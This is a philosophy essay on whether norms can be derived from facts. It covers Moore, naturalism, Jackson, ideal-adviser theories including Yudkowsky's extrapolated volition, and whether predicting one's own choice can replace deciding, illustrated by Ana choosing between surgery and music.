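Even if we can't derive norms from facts by logic alone, we might be able to do so with the help of definitions. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", we could infer that a life was good from a description of how pleasant it was. G. E. Moore argued against all such definitions in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Anyone who understands the word "bachelor" knows that a bachelor is unmarried, but someone who understands both "good" and "pleasant" can still sensibly ask whether a pleasant life is a good one. Moore thought the question would stay open if we replaced pleasantness with any other natural property, meaning the kind of property that the sciences study. He concluded that "good" can't be defined in terms of natural properties, and that goodness is not itself a natural property.

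The test is not entirely reliable, because a correct definition can surprise us. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how to define knowledge, and even if one of them gets it right, competent speakers may still doubt the definition. So an open question is only some evidence that two expressions differ in meaning. The evidence is fairly strong for "good" and "pleasant", since many people who understand both words deny that every pleasant life is good. It is weaker for a complicated definition that nobody has thought through.

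The philosopher Connie Rosati attributes the openness to our being agents rather than to what our words mean. Agents can step back from any description of themselves and ask whether to go along with it. If Ana reads that she has always followed her feelings, she can ask whether to continue. If she reads that on reflection she prefers people who question their feelings, she can question that preference too. This explains why even a correct new definition of "good" may not end her doubts about what to pursue.

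Rosati seems right about why deliberation can always continue. But being able to question something doesn't show that it leaves anything undecided. An anxious accountant can question a sum she has already added correctly three times. Likewise, Ana may be able to doubt a description that contains everything relevant to her choice. Her ability to doubt is also a psychological fact, so a good descriptive account of agents would include it.

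### Water and goodness

Naturalists have a more direct answer to Moore. Before modern chemistry, people who understood the word "water" could sensibly have doubted that water was H₂O, because the two expressions don't mean the same thing. Yet water is H₂O, as chemists discovered by investigation. Goodness might similarly be a natural property even though "good" doesn't mean the same as any scientific description. Pigden, who opposes naturalism, accepts that this possibility blocks Moore's inference from the meaning of "good" to what goodness is.

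The comparison with water shows that the identity is possible but gives little help in finding it. Chemists could start with samples from rivers and wells, which everyone agreed were water, and look for what those samples had in common. We can also collect examples of good lives, but people disagree about more of them, and some of the disagreements are about what Ana wants to know. If she counts her teacher's life as good and her brother doesn't, they will be studying different samples.

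Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raise a deeper objection. Suppose the clear liquid in the rivers of a distant planet were a chemical other than H2O, and the inhabitants called it "water". We wouldn't disagree with them about what water is, because they would be using the word for something else. Suppose they also use "good" to guide their choices, but apply it to whatever brings honour to their families, while we apply it to whatever makes people happy. We would probably think that we disagreed with them about how to live. If so, seeing what usually leads people to use a word can tell us what "water" refers to, but not what "good" refers to. A naturalist could reply that something else determines what "good" refers to, but would then have to say what it is.

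Suppose naturalists are right that goodness is some natural property N. Ana could then reason that surgery would give her life more N, that N is goodness, and that surgery would therefore give her a better life. Her second premise is a bridge principle. It would be true, but as Pigden observes, we can properly call such an identity moral, so her argument doesn't violate Hume's law.

### Facts that leave no alternative

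Frank Jackson argues for a stronger conclusion in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). He starts from the widely accepted idea that what people ought to do supervenes on the descriptive facts. This means that if Ana ought to be a surgeon in one possible world, she also ought to be one in any world with the same descriptive facts.

Imagine again that there are only three possible worlds, each with its own descriptive facts, and that Ana ought to be a surgeon only in World 1 and World 3. Then "Ana ought to be a surgeon" is true in exactly the same worlds as the purely descriptive sentence "the facts are as they are in World 1 or as they are in World 3". With infinitely many worlds, the sentence would be infinitely long, but the method would be the same. So every normative claim has a descriptive equivalent that is true in the same worlds. Jackson adds that properties that necessarily apply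 to the same things are one property, and concludes that normative properties are descriptive ones.

His last step is doubtful. No closed figure with straight sides could have three sides without three angles, or three angles without three sides, yet having three sides and having three angles seem to be different properties. The earlier steps are harder to reject, because rejecting them means accepting that two people could be exactly alike, in exactly similar circumstances, and still differ for no reason in what they ought to do.

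This seems to contradict Russell, whose table kept the descriptive facts the same and changed what Ana ought to do. But logic allows combinations that aren't really possible. "This glass contains water, but no H₂O" isn't a logical contradiction, although no such glass is possible. Similarly, perhaps only one row of Russell's table is really possible, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Pigden makes this point about supervenience in general. Even if certain facts necessarily bring certain norms with them, that isn't true by logic alone.

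Jackson's argument doesn't help Ana find out what she ought to do either. To construct the descriptive equivalent of "Ana ought to be a surgeon", we first had to know that she ought to be one in World 1 and World 3. If her brother thinks she ought to be one only in World 2, he can accept everything Jackson says about supervenience and still write down a different descriptive sentence. At most one of the two sentences is the right equivalent, and supervenience doesn't determine which.

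### Three gaps

The "is-ought gap" may refer to a gap in logic, in what we can know, or in what exists.

None of these replies closes the logical gap between facts and norms once we restate it to exclude Prior's examples. Searle seems to need the norm that promises bind us, naturalists need the premise that goodness is some natural property N, and Jackson needs a premise about which facts go with which norms. Each addition may be true, even necessarily true, but we can't derive it from logic alone.

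The case for a gap in knowledge is weaker, because we learn a great deal without deducing it. Past sunrises don't entail that the sun will rise tomorrow, but they give us excellent reason to believe it. Ana might learn in a similar way that surgery is the better life for her. But we predict sunrises from observed sunrises, so she would need some cases in which she could already tell that a life was worth living. If she may start from judgements like "my teacher has wasted his talent", she can generalise from them, test them against new cases and revise them. If she has to start from facts that involve no such judgement, neither the comparison with water nor Jackson's argument gives her a way to begin, though that doesn't prove that nobody will find one.

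The arguments for the third gap are the weakest. Moore argued that since we can't define goodness in natural terms, it isn't a natural property. The example of water shows that this conclusion doesn't follow, and it doesn't follow from Hume's law either. These arguments don't settle whether what Ana ought to do is just a matter of the ordinary facts about her and the people she could help, or something further.

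None of the three gaps is a reason to think that Ana's choice lacks a causal explanation. A psychologist explaining it has to reach the conclusion "Ana chose surgery", which contains no "ought". He may have to mention her bridge principles, since she might have chosen surgery because she believed that she ought to help as many people as possible. But "Ana believes that she ought to help people" is a description of Ana, and it would still be true if her belief were mistaken.

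Causes and reasons can seem to compete because we ignore the causes of a choice when we evaluate it. In an example from Schwarz, Jack can take a bus to town for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but it would be absurd to advise him to hire it on the grounds that, if he did, he would be rich. We evaluate his choice by what it would lead to, even though we know that choices have causes. When Ana compares the two careers, she can ask how many people each would help and how much she would enjoy it, without asking what in her childhood would have led her to choose one or the other. The psychologist can still trace her choice to her uncle's death.

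## What one would want after ideal reflection

Ana could get from the facts to a goal with a bridge principle she could accept without first deciding between surgery and music. According to the most developed candidate, she should adopt the goals she would want herself to have if she were fully informed and reasoned well. Philosophers call such theories *ideal-adviser* or *full-information* theories. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces their inspiration to John Stuart Mill, who thought the better of two options for a person is the one she would prefer if fully acquainted with both.

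The idea is familiar from small choices. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. If I knew this and handed him box A, I would be doing what he asked without really helping him. In a sense, Fred wants box B, since he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

Ideal-adviser theories extend this from boxes to final goals. Their general form is:

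A⁺ is who person A would become if she received information I and went through process P. Goal G is right for A if and only if A⁺ would want A to have G, and it is right because A⁺ would want this.

On an ideal-adviser theory, a goal G is right for an agent A because A⁺, an idealized version of A, would want her to have it. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, includes "and because" in his definition. Without those words, someone who thinks that values exist independently of us could accept the definition and treat what A⁺ wants as good evidence of what those values are.

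The formula also concerns what A⁺ would want for A, which may differ from what A⁺ would want for herself. Peter Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, even if he would drink something else himself.

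Railton, David Lewis and Michael Smith proposed different versions of the formula in the 1980s and 1990s. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, suggested a version for all of humanity as the goal of a future, very powerful AI.

| | Whom we idealise | What we add | By what process | Whose verdict counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railton | One person | Full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances | Removing errors of reasoning | Her idealised self's, about what her actual self should want |
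| Lewis | The speaker and people like her | The fullest possible acquaintance, in imagination, with the thing in question | Imagining it | Theirs, about what they would then want to want |
| Smith | One person | All relevant true beliefs, and no false ones | Making her desires more coherent and unified | Her fully rational self's, which he expects to agree with everyone else's |
| Yudkowsky | Humanity | More knowledge and faster thinking | Becoming more like the people we wish we were, and growing up further together | Everyone's, where their wishes cohere |

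### The appeal of an ideal adviser

These theories can explain how people make mistakes about what to want. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing. Betty is passionate about a cause, and would reject the feeling if she knew it came from a desire to impress a friend. Denny is about to buy a grand piano for $10,000, though he knows the money could save several lives. If he imagined those lives vividly, he would give the money away. We can say that all three are mistaken without supposing that values exist independently of what anyone wants.

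The theories also make the normative question empirical in principle. A good enough psychologist could work out whether Ana would want to be a surgeon if she understood both careers perfectly, because that depends on how her mind works. But the answer still depends on what would motivate Ana. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, points out that if a person's good had no connection with what motivates her, it would be hard to see why she should take an interest in it. If an expert proved that beekeeping was the best life for Ana, although she would never care about bees however much she learned about them, she could reasonably ask what this had to do with her.

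The philosopher David Enoch objected in 2005 that the theories have no good reason to idealise people's wishes. We charge a watch's battery because we want the watch to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, if Ana's wishes are what make goals right for her, it isn't clear why we should improve them first.

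Sobel replies that information shows Ana what she is choosing between. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the taster cleanses her palate between flavours and tries them in different orders, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. The people running the test don't have to think she has a correct favourite apart from what she likes. This is a good reason to tell Ana what surgery is like, but a weaker reason for the other improvements in the table, such as making her desires more coherent.

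### Trying out every life

Sobel himself had argued fifteen years earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that full-information theories are unworkable, because A⁺ has to compare all the lives that A could lead and perhaps no single mind could do this.

If some experiences teach us things that no description can, as seeing red taught Mary, reports about those lives won't be enough, and A⁺ would have to live them herself. Suppose she lives them one after another and remembers them all. By the time she tries the life of a farmer who has never left his valley, she remembers cities, operating theatres and concert halls, so she can't find out what that life is like for someone who has known nothing else.

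Suppose instead that she forgets everything before each new life and gets all her memories back at the end. She now experiences each life as it really is. But she ranked surgery first as a surgeon and music first as a cellist. When her memories return, she has to combine the two rankings, and neither set of memories contains a method for doing so. A⁺'s standards change from one life to the next, so she can't compare lives the way an ice-cream taster compares flavours, by cleansing her palate and judging each one by the same standards.

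Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, discusses choices that change what a person values, such as between a religious and a secular life, or between art and business. To know firsthand what it is like to pray with complete confidence, A⁺ would need a faith that she couldn't have while finding prayer absurd, and remembering faith isn't the same as having it. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati also argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. If learning about every life changes A⁺ profoundly, Ana may no longer care about what A⁺ recommends.

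A defender can reply that A⁺ doesn't have to compare lives perfectly. People who have worked two jobs can often say which they preferred, and we trust them even though they changed in between. This seems right for Ana's two careers. But it doesn't answer another of Sobel's points, quoted by Murphy (1999), that the limits the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ana treasures an evening with her sister partly because there won't be many more of them. Someone who remembered ten thousand lives might find it hard to see what was special about one evening.

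### Music first or wards first

Suppose Ana⁺, the idealised Ana, could hold everything she learned in one mind. She would still have to learn it in some order.

Suppose a woman is deciding between music and surgery. In one version of her reflection, she starts with a season of concerts and learns to notice how a good player shapes a phrase. When she visits the hospital wards afterwards, she is impressed, but she keeps thinking how little room a surgeon's day leaves for the music she has come to love. In another version, she visits the wards first. She sits with a frightened man the night before his operation, and a week later she watches him walk out. At the concerts afterwards, she enjoys the playing but keeps thinking that the audience would have been fine without it. The two versions end up with different final goals, although both have seen the same patients and heard the same music.

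A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose her attachments to music and surgery both start at a strength of 5. Each season she spends on one adds 4 to that attachment, plus half its lead over the other or minus half its deficit.

| Order | After the first season | After the second season |
|---|---|---|
| Concerts, then wards | Music 9, surgery 5 | Music 9, surgery 7 |
| Wards, then concerts | Music 5, surgery 9 | Music 7, surgery 9 |

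In the first row, surgery gains only 2 in the second season, because it is 4 behind and loses half of that gap. More experience makes the difference larger. If she repeats both seasons in the same order, music rises to 14 and surgery only to 7.5. We could average the two orders, but the careers would then tie at 8. We would also have to justify giving the orders equal weight, much as Ana had to justify the weights she gave her selves.

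Order doesn't have to matter, though. Suppose each season instead moves the attachment halfway towards a fixed level, 8 for music and 9 for surgery. After one season of each, music is at 6.5 and surgery at 7 whichever came first, and with enough seasons they approach 8 and 9. Whether the order of Ana's reflection affects its result therefore depends on how experience changes her. Carlsmith notes that people's values often seem to develop by accident in real life. Someone falls in love with a medical student who admires the Stoics, moves to another state with her, and starts reading Seneca.

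### Extrapolating everyone

Yudkowsky's proposal for humanity allows for such accidents. He would have an AI work out what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. He uses three measures of how far to trust the result. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, as with Ana's two possible final goals. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now.

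The AI would act on wishes that cohere across people. Coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. Yudkowsky would also require much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, the AI might stop us from destroying the world's cheesecakes, but it shouldn't make us eat more of them. Where humanity's path depends on decisions it hasn't yet made, the AI should leave the options open. Ana's choice may well be like this, in which case the procedure would return the decision to her.

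For a group, the result can also depend on whether we look for agreement before or after extrapolating what each member would want on reflection. Suppose Ana, her brother and her sister inherit some money, and all three would currently like to give it to a music school. If each reflected alone for years, one might come to prefer a hospital and another a park, so extrapolating each person's wishes first may leave no agreement at all. If we look for agreement now, we find the music school and can then ask what they would want for it after further thought. The blog post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* recommends looking for agreement first, because it becomes harder to find the further we extrapolate.

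Yudkowsky thought that programmers would need only a starting version of the procedure that was good enough to work out which procedure people would want instead. But he acknowledged that different starting versions might lead to different final ones, each acceptable by its own standards.

### Choosing an idealisation

Carlsmith argues that the same problem affects ideal-adviser theories in general. It wouldn't arise for an agent like the paperclip maximiser if its goal were written in a separate part of its program, because we could make the agent more intelligent without changing that part. We also wouldn't need to idealise the agent, since we could just read the goal. People's beliefs, desires and habits are too tangled for us to do either. We can't require that the process of idealisation preserve Ana's real values, since on these theories her real values are whatever that process produces.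 Yet some processes must be wrong, because brainwashing could also give her clear and consistent goals.

We might try to choose a process without relying on anyone's attitudes by adding only information, but that may not resolve a conflict between two things Ana wants for their own sake. If we add that she should be calm, we have to say why her calm wishes count for more than her passionate ones. Full information would also change her almost beyond recognition. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. This being tells him that creating a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake, but can't explain why in terms he would understand. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone wrong.

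We could instead use the process that Ana currently favours, but she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about her career. If she wants to beat her rivals and also wishes she weren't so competitive, we need a reason to give priority to the wish about her desires. This approach would also leave us no way to criticise her present views about reflection, even if they led her to a process that preserved her present errors.

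We could choose the reflection process that Ana would favour if she were idealised. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. We could require only that she approve of the process afterwards, but brainwashing can pass that test. We could have ten copies of Ana check each step of her reasoning for a thousand years, but then we could ask why we chose ten copies rather than a hundred, or why nobody checks the copies' reasoning.

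Carlsmith concludes that our idealised selves are possible advisers, and that we have to choose how much authority to give them. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith thinks this would be just another fact about his friend, who could reject that self. If we need a judgement about value to choose between idealisations, an ideal-adviser theory can't be the source of all such judgements. This doesn't show that all idealisations are equally good.

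### Counsel and manipulation

Much of the difficulty comes from the requirement that Ana reason *well*. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) has a similar difficulty defining manipulation. He wants future AI systems to give people good counsel without manipulating them, but counsel and manipulation can both change what people want. He thinks we call an interaction counsel or manipulation partly based on whether we approve of it.

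Suppose Ana's cello teacher knows how the order of her experiences will affect her. He tells her no lies and hides no facts about either career. He simply arranges for her to hear a season of concerts before she visits a ward, and she ends up a cellist. Byrnes and Carlsmith discuss several tests that we could use to decide whether he manipulated her:

- *Would she have wanted something else if he had done nothing?* Perhaps, but the same could be true if a friend told her how many hours surgeons work.
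- *Would his method have worked for any goal?* It would have worked for surgery too, which counts against it. But people also grow attached to their home town whichever town it is, and some manipulative messages work only because of what they say.
- *Was he trying to make her want a particular thing?* He was, and this is a large part of what seems wrong. But a good teacher also cares what her pupils end up believing, and their beliefs affect what they want.
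- *Does she approve of it afterwards?* As with a nudge, she may approve only because he changed her values, so Byrnes thinks the judgement should ideally come beforehand.
- *Did he push her away from what she would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions?* Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result. It also can't help us here, because we would be using ideal reflection to define manipulation and the absence of manipulation to define ideal reflection.

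Byrnes guesses that no precise definition would be useful for his purpose. We can still confidently rule out some processes. Nobody would say that Ana had reasoned well if the teacher told her that every medical school had closed, or secretly drugged her during concerts. But if nobody has arranged the order, it seems acceptable for her to experience either the concerts or the wards first, and the two orders can lead her to opposite answers.

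### When advisers disagree

The choice between idealisations would matter less if all the reasonable ones led to the same goals. Smith expects fully rational people to agree. If they didn't, nobody would have reasons of the kind his theory describes. Carlsmith accepts that there may be some agreement. None of his plausible idealised selves wants to devote its life to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so.

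However, agreement among fully informed advisers isn't always a good sign. Suppose that everyone who tried a certain drug wanted nothing else from then on. If full information includes knowing what the drug is like, every fully informed adviser would recommend it. We would probably say that the drug had corrupted them all, but their agreement wouldn't show this.

If the advisers disagree, defenders can say that there is sometimes no fact about which goal is right. Some people are definitely bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates them from everyone else. Likewise, a goal could be definitely right for Ana if every reasonable idealisation supports it, definitely wrong if none does, and otherwise neither. Counting bricks would then be definitely wrong for her, while surgery and music might be neither definitely right nor definitely wrong. This wouldn't harm the theory and may describe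 her situation accurately, but it wouldn't tell her which career to choose.

Other defenders rely on the agent's own standards. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. If Ana wants to be someone who isn't swayed by flattery, that ideal is as much hers as her love of the cello, and she can use it to decide which changes would improve her. This helps when her ideals agree, but they may conflict.

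In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, one reader suggests idealising in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. Ana could begin by trusting a version of herself who has slept well and talked to ten surgeons and ten cellists, and let that version choose the next improvement. She would never have to trust a mind the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith agrees that deferring to such a process would be reasonable. But the reader admits that even simple steps involve value judgements, because they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Ana's decision to talk to the surgeons first may already change that balance.

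However many steps Ana takes, the last version of her will have no better-informed version to consult. Carlsmith imagines someone who believes that he should do whatever he would do with full information, and who then gets it. When he asks himself what he should do, the answer by his own definition is whatever he would do, which he hasn't decided yet.

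## Deciding compared with predicting one's own decision

A fully informed person who still hasn't decided might ask someone else to predict her decision. Suppose a psychologist who has followed Ana since childhood tells her that she will accept the place at medical school on Friday. He has made hundreds of predictions like this and has never been wrong.

The forecast is useful because she can look for a flat near the hospital and warn her cello teacher. But on Friday she will still have to decide whether to sign the acceptance form. She was asking which goal to adopt, and the forecast is only about which goal she will adopt.

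The forecast might still help her indirectly. Suppose that when Ana thinks carefully about two options, she picks the better one 80 per cent of the time. If she starts out thinking the two careers are equally likely to be better, and then learns that careful thought would lead her to choose surgery, she should become 80 per cent confident that surgery is better. But to rely on her future self in this way, she needs to judge that her past choices turned out well, and she can't do that from a record of the choices alone. Her future self also has to do the thinking. If Ana reads the forecast on Monday and signs on Friday only because of it, the forecast comes true without anyone having thought carefully about the two careers.

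### Forecasts that change the choice

If the psychologist is going to show Ana his forecast, he has to allow for how she will react to it. Suppose he tells her that she has a probability p of choosing surgery, and that reading this gives her an actual probability r(p) of choosing it. His forecast is accurate only if r(p) = p. Whether he can find such a number depends on what she is like:

| How Ana reacts | r(p) | Accurate forecasts |
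|---|---|---|
| Slightly contrary | 0.9 − 0.5p | 0.6 |
| Wholly contrary | 0 if p is above 0.5, otherwise 1 | None |
| Suggestible | 1 if p is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 and 1 |

In 1954, Herbert Simon used this kind of reasoning to show that pollsters could in principle publish an accurate election forecast even if it influenced voters, as long as their reactions changed smoothly with the forecast. The wholly contrary Ana's reaction changes abruptly, so no forecast she reads can be accurate. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell (2019) considers the more general claim that we can't always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she doesn't choose at random. The contrary Ana supports only a limited version of this claim, because the psychologist can still predict her choice if he doesn't show her the forecast.

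The suggestible Ana is a harder case for anyone who hopes that a forecast could replace deliberation. If the forecaster tells her that she will certainly choose surgery, or that she will certainly choose the cello, she will do as he says. Either forecast would be accurate, so he can't use accuracy to choose between them. If he wants to help her, he has to work out which career would be better for her.

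### Betting on one's own choice

Some philosophers hold that while Ana is deciding, she can't rationally have any view about how likely she is to choose surgery. Isaac Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes predictions that express a full belief, such as "I will choose surgery", from predictions that express a judgement of probability. The first kind are true or false, but he thinks the second are neither. His thesis rules out both kinds during deliberation. Ruling out full beliefs is less surprising than ruling out probability judgements, because someone who is already certain what she will do seems to have nothing left to decide.

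Levi and Wolfgang Spohn support it with an argument about betting. Decision theorists often measure how confident someone is by the odds at which she would bet. If a ticket pays £1 when a certain horse wins, and the most you would pay for it is 30p, you are 30 per cent confident that the horse will win. Doubling both the price and the prize shouldn't change whether you would buy the ticket, at least for small sums.

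Suppose Ana is deciding whether to practise this evening or go to the cinema, and the cinema is worth £10 more to her. Her brother offers to sell her a betting ticket that pays out if she practises.

| Price | Prize if she practises | Price ÷ prize | Net gain if she practises | Buying and practising, compared with just going to the cinema | Does she buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4 | £8 | 0.50 | £4 | £6 worse | No |
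| £40 | £80 | 0.50 | £40 | £30 better | Yes |
| £380 | £400 | 0.95 | £20 | £10 better | Yes |

Ana refuses the first ticket and buys the second, though the odds are the same. She also buys the third, at much worse odds than the first. Someone who was 30 per cent confident that Ana would practise, and couldn't influence it, would refuse all three. Ana can make her own ticket win, so she only has to check whether the net gain makes up for missing the film. No single betting rate describes her behaviour, and if a probability is just a betting rate, she has no probability for practising.

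The argument depends heavily on that "if". A cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea, but the tea had a temperature before we measured it. Similarly, her brother's offer changes what Ana is likely to do, which makes betting a bad way to measure her confidence but doesn't show that she had none. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz examines the betting argument and concludes that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction.

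Levi and Spohn also argue that such probabilities would be useless. To compare surgery with music, Ana has to estimate what would happen if she chose each one, but she doesn't need to know how likely she is to choose it. This seems right about the comparison, but people have many beliefs that they don't need for the decision they are making. Ana's landlord has to know by Wednesday whether she is likely to leave, and she could honestly answer "probably".

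Levi has a further argument about what counts as an option. Suppose Ana is certain that she will choose rationally, and she has worked out that surgery is the rational choice. She can then be certain that she will choose surgery. If an option has to be something she might do for all she knows, music is no longer an option, and surgery is her best option only because it is the only one left. She could also never use a standard of rational choice to criticise her choices if she were certain to meet it. But few of us are certain that we will choose rationally. We can also define an option as something Ana would succeed in doing if she chose to, and music then remains an option even if she is sure that she won't choose it.

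The decision theorist James Joyce also rejects Levi's thesis but concedes part of what makes it attractive. He holds that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free needn't match her beliefs about what she will do to the evidence she had beforehand. The psychologist's records might make it 70 per cent likely that Ana will choose music. But if she decides on surgery, she can be confident that she will choose it, because her decision is itself excellent evidence. Joyce calls this confidence a belief about her action, whereas Levi wouldn't call it a prediction. They seem to agree that she can't settle what she will choose by consulting the records.

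Using these probabilities to evaluate options can also mislead an agent. Researchers in agent foundations discuss a computer whose program always picks A, so that it could pick B only if a cosmic ray damaged its memory. If it estimates the value of B conditional on picking B, the estimate will mostly reflect a world where its memory is damaged. Suppose Ana is 99 per cent sure that she will choose surgery. She thinks that if she chose music, there would be a 90 per cent chance that she had panicked, which would make her life as a cellist worth only 2, and a 10 per cent chance that she had thought it through, which would make it worth 8. The expected value of music is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6, which is low largely because she assumes that she would probably be choosing it in a panic.

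Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejects the arguments for Levi's thesis and suggests many uses for probabilities of this kind. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova agrees that some of those arguments fail, but thinks he has missed the most plausible version of the view. As Vavova states it, when you deliberate about what to do, it isn't rational to take into account predictions about what you are likely to do. Ana could accept that and still give her landlord a probability, as long as she didn't treat it as a reason to choose surgery.

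### The first-person standpoint

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) uses a thought experiment to show that predicting your own action differs from deciding on it, even when the prediction is beyond doubt. You volunteer for a psychology experiment, and neuroscientists put a chip in your brain that lets them control your thoughts and so your behaviour. They promise not to make you do anything out of character. They tell you that they plan to send you for a walk around the campus at lunchtime, and you believe them. You therefore predict that you will go for a walk, but you haven't yet decided to go. If you did decide, you would also have a view about your future, but you would base it on your reasons for walking, such as the good weather, and not on evidence that you are likely to walk.

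Christine Korsgaard had earlier used a similar device to argue that we have to act as if we were free. In her example, you know that a device in your brain is determining everything you think today. You decide to spend the morning working, then realise that the device must have made you decide this. So you rebel and go shopping, but then realise that it must have made you do that too. Trying to guess what the device will make you decide can only stop you from deciding anything. Korsgaard concludes that you have to ignore the device and make up your mind, even though it is still determining what you think.

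Richard Moran explains the difference between deciding and predicting by looking at how we answer questions about our own minds. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally look at the sky, not at your own psychology. If someone asks Ana what she intends to do with her life, she normally answers by considering surgery and music. She could instead look at herself as a psychologist would, and report that people with her history usually choose security. Moran thinks something has gone wrong if this is the only way she can answer, because she would be treating her intention as something that had happened to her.

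He takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. As the gambler approaches the gaming table, he expects his resolution, as a fact about himself, to hold him back, and finds that it doesn't. The resolution keeps him away only if he still accepts his reasons for it. But his record of broken resolutions is evidence that he may gamble again, and he would be foolish to ignore it when deciding whether to carry his savings with him.

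It would therefore be a mistake to ban self-prediction altogether. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) agrees, but also holds that the standards that would govern an ideally rational and strong-willed person still have some importance for people who fall short of them. Suppose Ana knows that if she keeps her cello in her flat, she will play it when she ought to be studying anatomy. She can sensibly leave it at her sister's. It would be different if she said that nobody could blame her for neglecting her studies tonight because she would only neglect them anyway. She would then be using a prediction about tonight to excuse herself from a decision she still has to make, rather than using a prediction about later evenings to arrange something now.

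This distinction is hard to apply to a choice as large as Ana's, because accepting the place at medical school is only the first of thousands of decisions. If she expects to drop out in her third year, that is a serious reason not to start. She can also ask whether she would have a good reason to drop out. If she wouldn't, she might do better to look for a way to prevent it.

### Plans and further truths

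These arguments show that a forecast can't replace a decision, but they don't explain why. Allan Gibbard and David Enoch offer opposite explanations. Both accept that Ana could believe a complete descriptive account of herself and still face a real question about what to do.

For Gibbard, when Ana concludes that surgery is the thing to do, she is adopting a plan rather than describing anything. People can plan for situations they will never be in, so she can also judge what others ought to do by planning for being in their position. If her brother thinks she ought to choose music, he disagrees with her about what to do in her position, even if they agree on every fact about her. Since a plan isn't a belief about how things are, Ana can have an accurate forecast of her decision and still lack a plan.

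An obvious worry is that people reason with normative claims just as they do with descriptive ones, and it isn't clear how one could reason with plans. Gibbard's answer is to treat a state of mind as ruling out combinations of facts and plans. Suppose Ana doesn't know whether the country is short of surgeons, and hasn't decided on a career. There are four combinations:

1. There is a shortage, and the plan is surgery.
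2. There is a shortage, and the plan is music.
3. There is no shortage, and the plan is surgery.
4. There is no shortage, and the plan is music.

If she accepts that surgery is the thing to do in a shortage, she rules out the second combination. If she then learns that there is a shortage, she rules out the third and fourth. Only the first is left, so she has reasoned her way to a plan, using her view about what to do in a shortage as the bridge principle.

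Enoch argues that there are normative truths, that they don't depend on us, and that they are not natural facts of the kind a psychologist studies. He models his argument on a common reason for believing in electrons. Nobody has seen one, but we can't do without them in our best explanations, and explaining the world isn't a project we can reasonably give up. Enoch thinks deliberation is just as hard to give up:

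1. If we can't do without something in a project that we can't rationally give up, we are justified in believing in it.
2. Deciding what to do by deliberating is such a project.
3. We can't deliberate without normative truths.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are normative truths.

He defends the third step by contrasting deliberating with picking. In a supermarket, you pick one of twenty identical tins without wondering which is the right one. When Ana thinks about her career, she is trying to get the answer right, which would make little sense if she believed no answer was better than any other until she chose one.

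One main difficulty for the argument is that needing to believe something doesn't make it true. Someone may need to believe that he will recover in order to bear his treatment, but his need isn't evidence that he will. Enoch can reply that the argument about electrons has the same weakness, because nothing guarantees that the world can be explained. This is a fair reply to people who accept that argument, though positing electrons also helps us predict new observations, and positing normative truths doesn't obviously do anything similar.

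The other difficulty is that Ana may not need a standard independent of her, as Enoch supposes she does. She has to think that she could get the answer wrong, but the standard for a right answer might be what she would plan after thinking it through better, or what matters most to her. Gibbard can say that someone who plans carefully will feel exactly as though she is looking for a truth. Enoch would answer that if Ana came to believe the standard was only another fact about her psychology, she could ask why she should follow it. I think that answer has some force, but it doesn't establish that the standard must be independent of her.

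Suppose the psychologist adds a sentence to his account of Ana: "You ought to choose surgery." If Enoch is right, the psychologist may have added a missing fact, and if the sentence is true, it answers Ana's question. Gibbard would say that Ana can't accept the sentence without adopting a plan; if she could, it would be just another description.

Justin Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, challenges views like Enoch's on this point, although his target is Timothy Williamson. He grants that there may be normative truths independent of our minds and that we may know many of them, but argues that knowing what we ought to do, understood as knowing a fact, doesn't settle what to do. Another community could have a rival word, "ought*", whose standards are just as definite as ours. If Ana ought to choose surgery and ought* to choose music, she still has to decide which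 kind of fact to act on. Enoch could insist that only one of these words refers to what really matters. Ana would then need to recognise which one, and this recognition would have to move her in a way that no ordinary fact does.

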